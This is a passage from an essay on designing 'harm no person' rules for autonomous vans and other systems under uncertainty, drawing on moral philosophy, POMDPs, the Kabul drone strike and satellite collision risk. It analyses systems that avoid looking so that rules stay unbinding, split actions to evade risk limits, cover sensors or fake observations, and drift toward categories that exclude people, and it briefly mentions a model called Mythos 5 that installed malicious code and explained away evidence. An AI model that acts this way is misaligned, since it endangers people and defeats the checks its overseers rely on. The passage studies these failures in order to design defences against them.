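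All the limits so far apply to a single action, but risks add up over actions just as they do over people. A limit that looks strict for one action can therefore be indefensible for a working vehicle. If a van makes 40 manoeuvres a day, each at the full 0.5% risk, it has an 18% chance of hitting somebody that day, assuming the risks are independent. Over 10,000 manoeuvres it would hit 50 people on average.

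The result also depends on what counts as one action. Suppose the van, which may not reverse at a risk of 2%, splits the manoeuvre into four equal moves, each with a risk of about 0.5%. Each move passes, but if the van learns nothing between moves, it runs the same 2% risk without breaking its rule. According to *Probabilistic Collision Risk Estimation through Gauss-Legendre Cubature and Non-Homogeneous Poisson Processes* (2025), many planners limit only the highest risk at any one point along the path. Serfling and colleagues' limit of 5% applies to each twentieth of a second. Over a two-second plan, that would permit a total risk of 87% if the steps were independent. The steps are not independent, because a robot that is about to hit someone in one step is usually about to hit them in the next, but the per-step limit alone doesn't show where between 5% and 87% the total lies. The 2025 paper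 instead calculates the risk over a continuous period, so dividing a plan into smaller steps doesn't change the result.

A limit over a lifetime closes this loophole but is much stricter. To keep the chance of hitting anybody in 10,000 manoeuvres below 0.5%, the van may run a risk of only about one in two million each time. Starting from 2%, it would need five further independent looks that each miss only 10% of people. Real sensors are unlikely to fail so independently.

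Under a lifetime limit, a van that has driven cautiously for years may have most of its allowance left, and nothing in the limit stops it from using it all on one reckless delivery. A van that has used up its allowance can never move again, even in an empty field. If the operator replaces it, the new van gets a full allowance, though the people in the yard are the same. Attaching the limit to the yard or the fleet avoids the last problem, and a ceiling on each action prevents the reckless delivery, so a designer probably needs both.

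### Deciding to look, and acting on a description

The five rules test a proposed action. They don't generate alternatives, such as moving the van forward half a metre for a better view, although that may be the easiest way to satisfy them. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) can include such steps. It is the standard model for decisions by a system that doesn't know the full state of the world. It specifies the possible states, actions and observations, how likely each action is to lead to each state, how likely each observation is in each state, and a reward or penalty for every action. The system keeps a probability for each state, updates it after each observation, and follows a plan that branches on what it observes.

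Sanner and Kersting (2010), in *Symbolic Dynamic Programming for First-Order POMDPs*, use an example with doors. Opening a door earns 10 if there is only food behind it and costs 100 if there is a tiger. Listening costs 1. It works 70% of the time, and otherwise the listener hears noise from every door. If a door has a 50% chance of hiding a tiger, opening it at once is worth

0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 100 = −45

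Listening first is worthwhile because silence at a door proves that the door is safe. Sanner and Kersting's method finds plans that work for any number of doors, but it assumes the system knows which doors exist.

*First-Order Open-Universe POMDPs* (Srivastava, Russell and colleagues, 2014) extends the model to objects whose existence and identity are uncertain. It adds decisions to a probabilistic programming language and adapts point-based value iteration, an existing method that finds good plans for a selection of probability distributions instead of every possible one. The result can handle cases that earlier methods could not represent or solve, such as seeing a new object and picking it up.

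The hard part is describing what the system can observe and do. Suppose a simulated yard contains person 3, who is behind the pallets. A programmer could write "if person 3 is behind the pallets, wait", which would work in the simulation. A real van could not follow this rule, because its sensors report a shape at a position, without the label "person 3". Srivastava and colleagues define their language so that the decision problems it produces are provably consistent with the system's actual sensors and actuators.

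A system must often refer to an object by a description, such as "whatever is in the box". Ngo and Toussaint (2014), in *Model-Based Relational RL When Object Existence is Partially Observable*, give an undiscovered object a placeholder marked "existence uncertain". Their robot learns from experience that opening a closed box can replace the marker with a definite object. The placeholder's name can be any unused number, since nothing yet distinguishes one undiscovered object from another. *Online Grounding of Symbolic Planning Domains in Unknown Environments* (2021) states a robot's goals in the form "there is some object such that ...". The robot must explore and find an actual object that fits before it can complete the task. *Integrating Human-Provided Information Into Belief State Representation Using Dynamic Factorization* (2018) describes such planning as significantly more complex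 than planning with a known set of objects.

"Harm no person" is easier to follow than "fetch an apple" in one respect, which is that the system doesn't have to find a particular individual first. To keep clear of whoever is behind the pallets, the van needs to know only the place, and it can slow down or sound its horn without establishing who is there, or whether anyone is. A duty to warn every worker by text message does require finding individuals, because the software can't send a message to "whoever is behind the pallets" until it has matched that description to somebody with a phone number.

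## Absolute prohibitions under doubt about whether anyone is there

A 0.5% limit on the chance of hitting anybody lets the van take small risks, but "harm no person" sounds stricter than that. Philosophers call a moral theory absolutist if it forbids some kinds of act however much good they would do. *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (Huemer, 2010) gives the examples of Immanuel Kant, who held that nobody may ever break a promise, and Elizabeth Anscombe, who held that nobody may ever knowingly punish a person for a crime they did not commit. Such theories are clear when people know all the facts, but much less clear about an act that might harm somebody who might be there.

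### The two skiers

The best-known argument that absolute bans fail under risk comes from Smith and Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*. It runs as follows:

1. An absolute ban forbids a kind of act, such as killing an innocent person, whatever the alternatives are.
2. People are almost never certain whether an act is of that kind, so the ban needs a rule for acts that might be.
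3. The rule cannot forbid every act that has some chance of breaking the ban, because almost every act has one.
4. It cannot forbid only acts that are certain to break the ban, because hardly any are, and the ban would almost never apply.
5. That leaves a threshold, a probability above which the ban applies.
6. Whatever the threshold, two acts can each fall below it while the pair exceeds it. The rule then permits each act but forbids doing both.

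Tarsney's *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists* retells a case that illustrates the last step. Two skiers are heading down a mountain on different paths. Each will set off an avalanche that kills ten people unless a marksman shoots that skier first. The marksman's moral theory requires killing a deliberate attacker to save others, but absolutely forbids killing someone who poses a threat innocently. The marksman does not know whether either skier means to cause an avalanche.

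Suppose the threshold is 10%, and each skier independently has a 9% chance of being innocent. The marksman ought to shoot the first skier and ought to shoot the second. But the chance that at least one of them is innocent is 1 − 0.91², or about 17%, so the marksman ought not to shoot both.

Two acts can each be permitted even though doing both is forbidden. In one of Huemer's examples, a bomb-disposal worker may cut the red wire or the blue wire, but cutting both sets off the bomb. In that case, one cut changes the effect of the other. Shooting one skier doesn't affect the other, so Huemer argues that if each shot is right whether or not the marksman fires the other, firing both should be right too.

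According to *Morality Under Risk* (Lee-Stronach 2018), Patrick Hawley replies that we should rule out any option above the threshold, including shooting both skiers, and then choose among the rest. The marksman would shoot only one skier. Huemer objects that a threshold for whole series of acts forbids far too much. Suppose the threshold is a 10% chance of punishing an innocent person, and courts convict only when the chance of innocence is below 0.01%. Over a million convictions, they could still punish up to 100 innocent people on average, so the rule would forbid the justice system. If each juror had a separate risk limit instead, two members of the same jury might need different standards of proof, depending on the trials they had already sat through. A lifetime limit on the van's risk leads to similar oddities.

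The skiers are in plain view and the doubt is about their innocence, whereas in the yard the doubt is about whether anyone is there. Smith and Jackson's argument applies equally to both cases, because it uses only the probability that an act breaks the ban. If the threshold is 0.5%, and the van has two manoeuvres to make, each with an independent 0.4% chance of hitting somebody unseen, it may make either of them but not both, because the combined risk is about 0.8%. Not all the replies to the argument apply equally to both cases, since some depend on knowing whom an act endangers.

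### Banning only intended harm

A ban can avoid a threshold by covering only harm that somebody intends, as it does under the doctrine of double effect. A good enough purpose can then justify harm that they merely foresee. A pilot may bomb an arms factory even though the explosion will probably kill people who live nearby, but may not bomb their houses to frighten the enemy into surrender. If people could be certain of their own intentions, they could always be certain of obeying this ban.

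Huemer replies that the problem returns. The pilot who bombs the houses can say that the plan did not require anyone innocent to die, since the enemy would have been just as frightened if everybody below had been a soldier. To reject that excuse, the doctrine has to forbid intentionally harming people who are probably innocent, which requires a threshold for how probable their innocence must be.

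A more basic drawback of the doctrine is that a ban on intended harm doesn't protect unseen people, because nobody intends to hit a person they don't know is there. The ban would never stop the van from reversing over someone unseen. It also wouldn't have protected the strangers who installed Mythos 5's malicious code, because the model aimed the code at a fictional company. In both cases, all the protection would have to come from the weaker rule about side effects.

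### Claims that belong to individuals

In 2008 the philosophers Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch defended the threshold by arguing that the ban protects each person's claim not to be killed, and that a pair of people has no further claim. On their view, the marksman must be "morally certain" about each skier separately, meaning that each skier's chance of being innocent is below the threshold. The marksman may then shoot both, because there is no such person as "skier 1 or skier 2" who could object. By the same reasoning, criminal courts are permissible even though they are almost certain to convict some innocent person each year, because the risk to any particular innocent person is small.

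This is a moral argument for the per-person limit, and it has the same weakness. Lee-Stronach points out that a duty not to harm people can be read as a duty to particular people or as a duty to whoever happens to be affected. The reply works only on the first reading. On the second, shooting both skiers has a 17% chance of wronging somebody.

When the doubt is about whether anyone is there, only the second reading protects anybody. If many people each have a small chance of standing unseen in the van's path, the risk to each may be too low to give any of them a claim to have the van stopped, even when the total risk is well above the threshold.

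Tenenbaum (2017), in *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, gives an extreme case. Suppose that driving to a shop for running shoes would release a virus that spreads rapidly from person to person around the world. At any moment exactly one person is not immune, and the virus will almost certainly reach someone while they are not immune and kill them within the hour. Each person's risk is about one in seven billion, which would be acceptable on an ordinary drive. Yet driving to the shop is plainly wrong. Tenenbaum explains that the lack of an identified victim makes no difference, because imposing a risk is wrong in virtue of what happens if things go badly, and in that case a particular person will have been wronged.

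Huemer gives a wartime example in which the individual threshold is 10%. A soldier can end a just war by any of three tactics, each of which would save far more lives than it takes. The soldier can shoot the enemy leader's brother, who may be a civilian; bomb a building whose 500 occupants are either all civilians or all combatants; or have a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it with a nuclear missile.

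| Tactic | Highest risk to any one civilian | Civilian deaths on average |
|---|---|---|
| Shoot the brother | 10.1% | 0.1 |
| Bomb the building | 10% | 50 |
| Destroy a random city | 10% | 1,000,000 |

The individual threshold forbids only the first tactic. A soldier forced to choose between the brother and the cities would have to destroy a city, because nobody knows in advance which million people will die.

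Tarsney argues against absolutism as a whole by starting with risks to unidentified people. If one may run a 1% risk of killing an innocent person to save ten others, then a thousand people may each do so, and one person may do so a thousand times over a lifetime. The same person could also take all thousand risks at once by choosing to press a single button. The chance that at least one innocent person dies is then about 99.996%. It should make no difference if the risks are linked so that exactly ten innocent people will die, or if the person pressing the button learns their names. But pressing the button would then mean killing ten named people to save ten thousand, which an absolutist must forbid.

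An absolutist who accepts the first step must reject a later one. Rejecting the step about names would imply that killing people is permissible as long as one avoids finding out who they are. Tarsney thinks the least bad option is to reject the step from a thousand choices to one, so that the threshold applies to each choice separately. But it is hard to say what counts as one choice for a person, and harder for a van's planner, which can divide one manoeuvre into several.

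### Kinds of act instead of probabilities

Tenenbaum rejects the idea that bans need a numerical threshold. If people should produce as much value as possible, they have a reason to multiply the value of each outcome by its probability. A ban on killing gives them no such reason, because it concerns what they do, not how much of something they bring about. Tenenbaum treats killing somebody, endangering somebody and exposing somebody to a trivial risk as different kinds of act with separate rules. People may not kill, may endanger a life only for a very significant good, such as stopping a murderer, and may impose trivial risks for small goods.

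The boundaries between these kinds are vague, and probability alone does not determine them. A passenger riding home with a bad driver may be more likely to die than a person whom a hopeless marksman shoots at a few times from ten metres, but only the shooting counts as endangering somebody.

This reply works much better for unseen people. In one of Tenenbaum's main examples, a farmer could save days by driving a truck of wheat across fields where local children often play. The truck is so high that the farmer would not see them. Driving across is wrong, even though the farmer has no particular child in mind and there may be none in the fields. During the harvest season, a strictly enforced rule keeps children out. A driver carrying food to a famine may then cross, and Tenenbaum thinks the driver probably must.

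A designer could sort the van's manoeuvres in the same way. Reversing past a stack of pallets while staff walk about would count as endangering somebody, and reversing inside a fenced lane with a locked gate would count as a trivial risk. This gives the software a rule for the situations people have sorted in advance, but no method for any others.

Tenenbaum's answer to the skier case also relies on knowledge. The marksman may shoot only somebody he *knows* to be a deliberate attacker, so there are no probabilities to add up. The matching rule for the van would let it reverse only when it knows that nobody is there. But Tenenbaum allows that people can lose knowledge when the stakes rise. A man who knows that his llama does not spit may no longer know it once he hears that the saliva would leave the next child in lifelong agony. Somebody still has to decide how much evidence amounts to knowledge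 at given stakes, which for a machine is very close to setting a threshold.

Tenenbaum accepts that a policy of taking repeated risks can be wrong even if each risk is permissible, a result that critics find absurd. Suppose an office worker brings a dog to work, and one colleague has a dangerous allergy that would matter only if the two of them got stuck in a lift with it. A few lift rides a day are fine. If the worker then takes a job operating the lift, with the dog always there, each ride is as safe as before but the total risk is serious. Adopting a policy is an act in its own right, so it has to be judged separately from each ride. Putting a fleet of vans to work is likewise a different act from reversing one van, so the company has to justify the fleet's total risk even if every manoeuvre passes its check.

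### Where a threshold could come from

Critics also complain that any threshold is arbitrary. Tarsney derives one from a principle called stochastic dominance. One option dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach at least one level.

Let *p* be the chance that somebody is in the van's path. If somebody is there, reversing breaks an absolute duty, which counts as the worst possible outcome, and waiting fulfils the duty, which counts as the best. If nobody is there, reversing is slightly better than waiting, because the delivery arrives on time. Waiting therefore does at least as well as an on-time delivery with probability *p*, and reversing does so with probability 1 − p. Waiting dominates when

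p ≥ 1 − p, which means p ≥ 0.5

The derivation needs only *p*, so it works even if no one can identify the person at risk. But a rule that forbids reversing a van at a probability of 50% and allows it at 49% is far too weak. Tarsney concedes that the result is implausible for grave wrongs and treats it as a minimum, to which an absolutist can add stricter principles.

Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019), in *Axiological Absolutism and Risk*, defend the view that one should save a life rather than prevent any number of mild headaches. They argue that orthodox expected utility theory, which weighs the value of each outcome by its probability, can handle this view under risk. In an ordinary sum, enough headaches would eventually outweigh a life, but a ceiling on the total value of the lesser good prevents this. Suppose a death counts as a loss of 1,000 and any number of on-time deliveries adds up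 to at most 5. A risk of death above 5/1,000, or 0.5%, then outweighs any number of deliveries. A 0.1% risk counts as a loss of 1, so a delivery worth more than 1 can justify it. The threshold is no longer arbitrary, because it follows from how much the two goods matter.

Expected utility counts a death the same whoever dies, so this approach already covers unseen people. It does not by itself remove the problem of the forbidden pair. Two manoeuvres with a 0.4% risk each have a combined expected loss of about 8, which is more than all possible deliveries are worth, though each could be permitted alone. Lee-Stronach therefore says in the thesis that the defence requires a principled account of whether to judge single actions or whole sequences. The ban is also absolute only against benefits whose total value is limited. If the van were carrying blood to a hospital, the benefit would be saving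 a life, and the risk to an unseen person would have to be weighed against it.

Huemer would also drop the ceiling. If a harm that is certain to happen gives a reason of weight *W* against an act, a chance *p* of that harm gives a reason of weight *p* × *W*, and a large enough benefit of any kind can outweigh that reason. This is simple to calculate and protects unseen people in proportion to the risk, but the prohibition is no longer absolute.

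In *Morality, Uncertainty*, Lee-Stronach proves that Smith and Jackson are right about theories that judge each act only by its own features. No such theory can give a verdict on every act, permit some risks, forbid others, and treat equivalent acts alike whether they are described one by one or as a series. A theory that compares an act with the available alternatives can escape the proof, for example by forbidding any act that carries more risk of wrongdoing than necessary. This is sensible for an ambulance, because waiting endangers a patient. But for the van in the yard, waiting is nearly always the safer alternative, so a rule that always puts the lowest risk first would keep it parked.

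### When something is there but its status is in doubt

The skier case concerns status, since the marksman knows that two people are there but not whether the ban covers them. The laws of war set a default for such cases in Article 50 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Armed forces must treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, so an attacker needs grounds for believing that somebody is a combatant.

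A default does not by itself settle how much doubt triggers it. When the United Kingdom ratified the treaty, it declared that the presumption applies only if substantial doubt remains after commanders have assessed the available information. The United States has not ratified the treaty, but since 2023 its military manual has instructed commanders to presume that people are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

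Treating an unidentified object as a person is the same kind of default. In logical form, with L as the entity list, it changes the check to

∀x ∈ L (¬ShownNotPerson(x) → ¬Harms(a, x))

An action must not harm any entity on the list unless the evidence shows that the entity is not a person. This default protects every doubtful entry on the list, but it does not add anyone to the list.

### Kabul, 29 August 2021

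A US drone strike in Kabul shows why both kinds of doubt matter. On 29 August 2021, three days after a suicide bombing at the airport, the drone fired a missile at a car in the courtyard of a house, killing ten civilians, including seven children. The US Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, reviewed the strike and presented his findings that November.

Intelligence had warned of an attack involving a white Toyota Corolla. The team followed a different white Corolla for about eight hours and interpreted the driver's actions as preparation for an attack. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. Said attributed the mistake to confirmation bias (reading new evidence as support for what one already believes), errors in carrying out the strike, and communication breakdowns. He found no violation of the laws of war.

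The team also believed that no children were in the courtyard. Video from about two minutes before the strike shows a child there. Said stressed that the child was easy to miss in real time unless a viewer was looking for one.

A presumption of civilian status could have protected Ahmadi only if the team had been in doubt about him, but confirmation bias had left them confident. Software can fail in the same way. If a classifier wrongly assigns a 99% probability that a crouching loader is a pallet, a default for doubtful objects will not apply to the loader.

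The team had no record that the children were there. Anyone who had noticed them would have counted them as civilians without needing a presumption.

Article 57 of the treaty comes closer to dealing with this. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify their targets and take all feasible precautions to avoid or minimise civilian deaths. They must also call off an attack if the civilian deaths they expect would be excessive compared with the military advantage. These duties apply even if the attackers haven't identified a particular civilian, and the expected deaths can include people nobody has seen. Suppose the courtyard of a city house holds an average of three unseen people at that time of day, and the number follows a Poisson distribution. The chance that it is empty is then only 5%, even if the video shows no movement. Said separated the two problems in a similar way, recommending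 procedures to counter confirmation bias and a review of how the military checks for civilians before a strike.

A rule could also set a presumption about presence, under which an observer who doubts whether anyone is there assumes that somebody is. Applied everywhere, this presumption would forbid almost everything, as in the third step of Smith and Jackson's argument, because some doubt always remains. It is workable for a small space that somebody can inspect and clear, such as a loading bay or the ground under a car. To overcome it, the observer needs evidence about every part of the space where a person could be, whereas overcoming a presumption about status takes evidence about one object already in view.

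## Rules that reward not looking

Suppose two lanes lead to the same loading bay, and each takes the van one minute. The van can see behind a stack of pallets from the east lane but not from the west lane. A loader is behind the pallets half the time, and if the van sees the loader, it must wait two minutes before reversing. When the van checks "harm no person" only against its entity list, the east lane takes two minutes on average and the west lane takes one. A planner that minimises delivery time will always choose the west lane, and the van will reverse past the pallets without knowing whether anybody is there.

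Nobody programmed the van to avoid finding people. The behaviour follows from four premises:

1. The system checks the rule against its own beliefs, such as its entity list.
2. Finding a person adds a restriction, and finding nobody lifts none.
3. The system's own choices affect whom it finds.
4. The system chooses the permitted plan that serves its task best, allowing for what it would find along the way.

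If all four hold, the system has a reason not to find people. A remedy has to make at least one of them false.

| Premise | Remedies aimed at it |
|---|---|
| The system checks the rule against its own beliefs | Ask people who know the site; test the system with planted dummies |
| Finding a person adds a restriction, and finding nobody lifts none | Forbid movement over ground that the system has not checked |
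| The system's choices affect whom it finds | Use a separate detector that the planner can't influence |
| The system chooses the plan that serves its task best | Penalise it for losing information |

### Avoidance, bias and neglect

A planner can deliberately avoid looking only if it predicts how looking would restrict it. A developer can test for this avoidance by removing the two-minute wait. If the van then uses both lanes equally, the wait had kept it out of the east lane.

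Better sensors do not fix biased reasoning, in which the system gets the evidence and explains it away, as Mythos 5 did when it argued itself back into believing it was in a simulation.

A system can fail to detect people even when it has no incentive to miss them. If mud covers the rear camera and the software has no routine for detecting the blockage, the van will miss people in both lanes, and removing the wait will not change that.

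Training can make a system avoid looking even if the system predicts nothing. Suppose a developer rewards a learned driving system for fast deliveries and deducts points only for hitting people it had detected. Training then strengthens any habit that leads to fewer stops, including approaching doorways from the side with the worse view.

### When a second look is worth its cost

An open-universe model gives unchecked ground some chance of holding a person, so finding nobody lowers the risk and can permit a manoeuvre that the rule had forbidden. This seems to remove the incentive not to look, but whether the van has a reason to look depends on how its current risk compares with the limit.

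After one look at the yard, the risk of hitting an unseen person is about 2%. Suppose the van can look again from a new position, with misses independent of those in the first look. It will find somebody in the path about 1.8% of the time. If it finds nobody, the risk falls to about 0.2%.

The value of information is how much better a decision-maker expects to do with an observation than without it. Suppose an on-time delivery is worth 1, staying put is worth 0, and the second look takes time worth 0.1.

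| Limit on the risk | Without the look | With the look | Value of the look |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Reverse: 1 | Reverse unless it finds somebody: 0.982 − 0.1 = 0.88 | −0.12 |
| 0.5% | Stay put: 0 | Reverse unless it finds somebody: 0.88 | +0.88 |
| 0.1% | Stay put: 0 | Still stay put: −0.1 | −0.1 |

With a limit of 0.5%, the planner would give up almost the whole value of the delivery to look. With a limit of 5%, it is already allowed to reverse, so looking can only take that permission away. With a limit of 0.1%, one look is not enough, so a planner that considers only a single look will stay where it is. One that considers two more looks can get the risk down to 0.02%.

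On average, looking doesn't change the probability. In the yard, it rises to nearly 100% in 1.8% of cases and falls to 0.2% in the rest, which averages to the original 2%. If a van is just below its limit, looking can therefore put it over the limit but brings no benefit under the rule.

Operations researchers have argued about this since 1974, when R. A. Blau's *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis* gave an example in which information had negative value under a chance constraint, and perfect information was worse than a sample. The same happens in the yard, where, with a limit of 5%, a free second look is worth −0.018 and a free look that finds everybody is worth −0.02.

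The paradox disappears if the planner weighs collisions as losses instead of limiting their probability. If a collision counts as a loss of 100, the van stays put without a second look, because the expected loss of 0.02 × 100 is more than the delivery is worth. A free second look is then worth 0.982 − 0.2, or about 0.78, and a perfect one is worth 0.98. Jagannathan proposed a change of this kind in 1985. *Response to “Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming”* objects that the new problem is not equivalent to the old one, so it does not refute Blau's example. The objection is correct, but a designer is free to change the problem, with the drawback that the rule is no longer absolute. *Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming* in effect recommends such a change, calling chance-constrained programming "seriously deficient as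 a modeling technique".

Another way to stop rewarding a system for not looking is to let it ignore what it learns. Free information can't hurt someone who may disregard it. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) shows that this holds even for agents that judge a plan by its worst expected result over a range of probability models, but that information can hurt such an agent if it must act on what it observes. In the yard, ignoring what it saw would mean seeing a loader and reversing anyway because the average risk over all deliveries is only 2%, which a safety rule has to forbid. Any hard limit that applies to what a system has already seen can therefore give it a reason not to look.

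All these calculations assume that the planner treats looking as an option. A safety filter that only vetoes unsafe moves doesn't consider looking. In simulations for *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability* (2026), a controller with such a filter stayed safe but got stuck because its estimate of the situation was too rough for it to reach the goal safely. A controller designed to gather information became unsafe while doing so, though it did reach the goal.

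### Worse data, lower risk

With satellites, poor data can directly lower the calculated risk. This effect, called probability dilution, also made a simulated robot speed up among pedestrians. When two objects in orbit are about to pass close to each other, software calculates their probability of colliding. NASA typically moves its satellite if that probability is at least 1 in 10,000, according to Hejduk, Snow and Newman in *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for “Dilution Region” Events*. Hejduk and Snow report in *Setting the Bar for the Replacement of the Probability of Collision Metric* that other major agencies also compare the probability with a threshold.

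A case with one dimension shows the effect. Let the danger zone extend one metre either side of a point, and suppose tracking puts an object exactly on that point, with a normally distributed error of standard deviation *s* metres. The probability that the object is in the zone is

2Φ(1/s) − 1

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The table also gives the result when the estimate is three metres from the centre.

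| Tracking error *s* | Estimate at the centre | Estimate 3 m from the centre |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 95% | 0.003% |
| 1 m | 68% | 2.3% |
| 3 m | 26% | 16% |
| 10 m | 8.0% | 7.6% |
| 100 m | 0.8% | 0.8% |

With a limit of 1%, an operator whose tracking is accurate to a metre has to act in both cases, but one whose error is above about 80 metres never has to, wherever the object is.

Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020), in *Confidence in confidence distributions!*, simulated two satellites that were only just on a collision course, with 100,000 noisy measurements at each level of noise. The noisier the data, the higher the probability of a miss the standard calculation gave. Cunen and colleagues trace the fault to the starting assumption that every relative position is equally likely. Since there is more space far from a satellite than near it, that assumption makes large distances more probable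 than small ones before any measurement.

They propose a confidence distribution instead, calibrated by how often it would be wrong in repeated use. In their simulation, it gave more than 95% confidence in a miss in only 5% of cases. For one noisy measurement, it gave 22% confidence in a collision, where the standard method gave just under 5%.

Balch, Martin and Ferson proved the false confidence theorem, which says that for any method of turning data into ordinary probabilities, there are false statements that the method will very often rate as very probable. *the false confidence theorem and bayesian reasoning*, a post on the forum LessWrong that defends the theorem, traces this to the requirement that the probabilities of a statement and its opposite add up to one. If poor data give "in the zone" a probability of only 0.8%, then "outside the zone" must get 99.2%.

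Comments on the post give the Bayesian reply. Collisions are rare, so a low probability is right for someone who knows almost nothing about two satellites. The theorem is also less surprising than it sounds. If someone draws a tiny circle around a bullet hole, anybody would have been nearly certain before the shot that the bullet would land outside it. An operator also can't lower the risk by discarding good data. If precise readings have shown a likely collision and the sensor then fails, the earlier readings still count.

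This reply justifies the probability but not the limit. An operator whose probability is 0.8% is allowed to do nothing if the limit is 1%. A measurement accurate to a metre would nearly always show that the object is well clear, but occasionally it would show that the object is in the zone, and the operator would have to manoeuvre. If the operator's only aim is to avoid manoeuvres, its best choice is not to measure, even though every probability it uses is correct.

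Satellite probabilities may not be correct in that sense either. Morris, Hejduk and Newman point out in *Issues with Satellite Collision Risk Aggregation* that the assumption of equally likely positions need not match how often each kind of close pass occurs. They also calculated the share of collisions that the usual threshold would catch if operators had to decide a day ahead. For three missions, it averaged 39%, 70% and 71%, counting only collisions with tracked objects.

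### Presuming the danger

One remedy is to presume a collision until the data rule it out. In the one-dimensional case, a test at the 1% level would clear an object only if its estimated position was at least 2.6 standard deviations from the centre. That distance is 2.6 metres when the standard deviation is 1 metre and about 260 metres when it is 100 metres. Poor data make this rule stricter, so the operator has a reason to get better data.

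Morris and colleagues calculate that such a test, set at 1 in 10,000, would catch 99.99% of direct hits however good the tracking was, but would require about eight times as many manoeuvres. A compromise is to use the highest probability that any smaller error would give. For the object three metres from the centre, that is 16%, even if the actual error is 100 metres. Satcat's *pc dilution*, the documentation for a tool that satellite operators use, describes this method and suggests requesting more tracking when the data are poor.

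Hejduk and colleagues concede that a low probability from poor data supports no conclusion about safety. They still recommend treating it like any other low probability, because manoeuvres carry their own risks and interrupt missions. They applied the stricter rules to past close passes of twelve NASA satellites. One day before the passes with poor data, the usual rule would have required 33 manoeuvres. The highest-probability rule would have required 75, and a rule that keeps a wide margin around the uncertain positions would have required 335.

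They also use the example of Space Fence, a radar that was about to start operating when they wrote in 2019. They expected it to multiply the number of tracked objects by three to ten. At the time, about 95% of potential collisions involved debris too small to track. The radar would not put anything new into orbit, so they saw no reason why ambiguous data from it should oblige operators to act on risks that those operators had accepted before it started.

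In this real case, detecting more objects would add duties, but that did not stop anybody from building the radar. The argument is weaker for a van, because a loader behind the pallets has not agreed to the risk, whereas a satellite operator has chosen to launch and mostly risks its own equipment.

### The world and the sensor record

In the west lane, the van keeps people off its list by choosing its view. A more capable system might also change what its sensors report. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) studies this possibility with an imaginary device, the delusion box, which lets an agent rewrite its observations before it receives them.

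They compared four kinds of agent. An agent that maximises a reward signal sets the box to show the highest reward, 1, at every step. Let *r* be the average reward it expects without the box, and *p* the probability it gives to the box being there. Using the box is worth at least *p*, and not using it is worth at most pr + (1 − p). The agent will therefore use the box once

p > 1/(2 − r)

which is two thirds when *r* is 0.5. An agent whose goal depends only on its observations shows itself the ones that count as success. An agent that tries to predict its observations makes them predictable. Only the agent that seeks knowledge avoids constant use of the box, because observations that it wrote itself would teach it nothing about the world.

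An AI system judged by its own camera feed could appear to obey "harm no person" by covering the lens, without needing a delusion box to fake its observations. Arbital's *Environmental goals* describes how designers want results in the world but train systems on sensor data. Taylor et al. (2016) discuss a system that is supposed to put a sandwich in a room, but could instead hold a photograph of one in front of the camera and put a rock of the right weight on the scale. They suggest comparing situations by the observations they would lead to later, since moving the camera would reveal the photograph, but note that a delusion box could fake those later observations too.

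*Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* recommends another approach, which is to define the goal in terms of the agent's model of the world. With an open-universe model, the van's rule is about people rather than detections. If somebody covers the lens, the expected number of people in the path is still 0.2. The calculated risk is then about 18%, compared with 2% after a proper look, so a 5% limit stops the van.

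This protection depends on an accurate model, which the same source illustrates with an agent that mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer. If the van's model wrongly puts the average number of people in the yard at 0.02, the risk with the lens covered is only 0.2%, and even a limit of 0.5% lets the van reverse blind. The model must also account for the lens being covered, or it will treat every black image as evidence of an empty yard.

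Later work builds rules of this kind into planners. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) accepts a plan only if, given the system's current beliefs, the probability of reaching a forbidden state is zero. Under this rule, a system that is unsure whether a plan is safe has to look before it can proceed. But if its beliefs leave out unseen people, it calculates a zero probability of hitting one, so the rule doesn't make it look for them.

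A goal defined in terms of a model can also lose its clear meaning when an agent replaces the model's ontology, the set of kinds of things the model contains. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this a crisis. Suppose an update replaces the van's list of people with a grid of occupied and free squares. Nothing in the new model counts as a person, so every action passes the safety rule, just as it does when the entity list is empty.

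A smaller change, such as an update that adds a category for "forklift driver", is harder to notice. If the rule still refers only to "person", the drivers lose their protection. A system that learns its own categories while earning rewards for fast deliveries may drift towards categories that include fewer people. De Blanc argues that agents need a well-defined procedure for such changes. As part of that procedure, the van's developers could run the new model on recorded scenes in which they know where everyone was, and check that the rule still covers each person.

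### Making the system look

Under a required standard of looking, the van may not move over ground it hasn't recently checked, so it can't proceed without looking. The duty in Article 57 to do everything feasible to verify a target is a standard of this kind.

*Risk Aware Adaptive Belief-dependent Probabilistically Constrained Continuous POMDP Planning* (2022) shows how to write a requirement to gather information as a constraint on a planner, which must gain at least a stated amount over the course of its plan. This suits exploration better than safety. A system can gain plenty of information by reading the labels on pallets, and if it wrongly estimates that the yard is almost certainly empty, it will also estimate that checking for people would yield almost no information. A standard based on coverage avoids both problems, for example by requiring a clear view of every square metre of the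 path within the last two seconds. The standard must also specify the light and distance at which the detector is known to work, because otherwise a scan in the dark would count as a clear view.

A separate detector prevents the planner from choosing where to look, but only if the planner does not control where the detector points. A second camera on the van still could not see behind the pallets from the west lane, but a camera on a pole in the yard could see there whichever lane the van took. The planner could still learn where the pole camera's blind spots are and route the van through them. The detector should therefore report which ground it can see as well as whom it has found, so that the rule can treat the rest as unchecked. Developers should also train the detector separately from the planner, because rewards for fast deliveries can make it worse at finding people.

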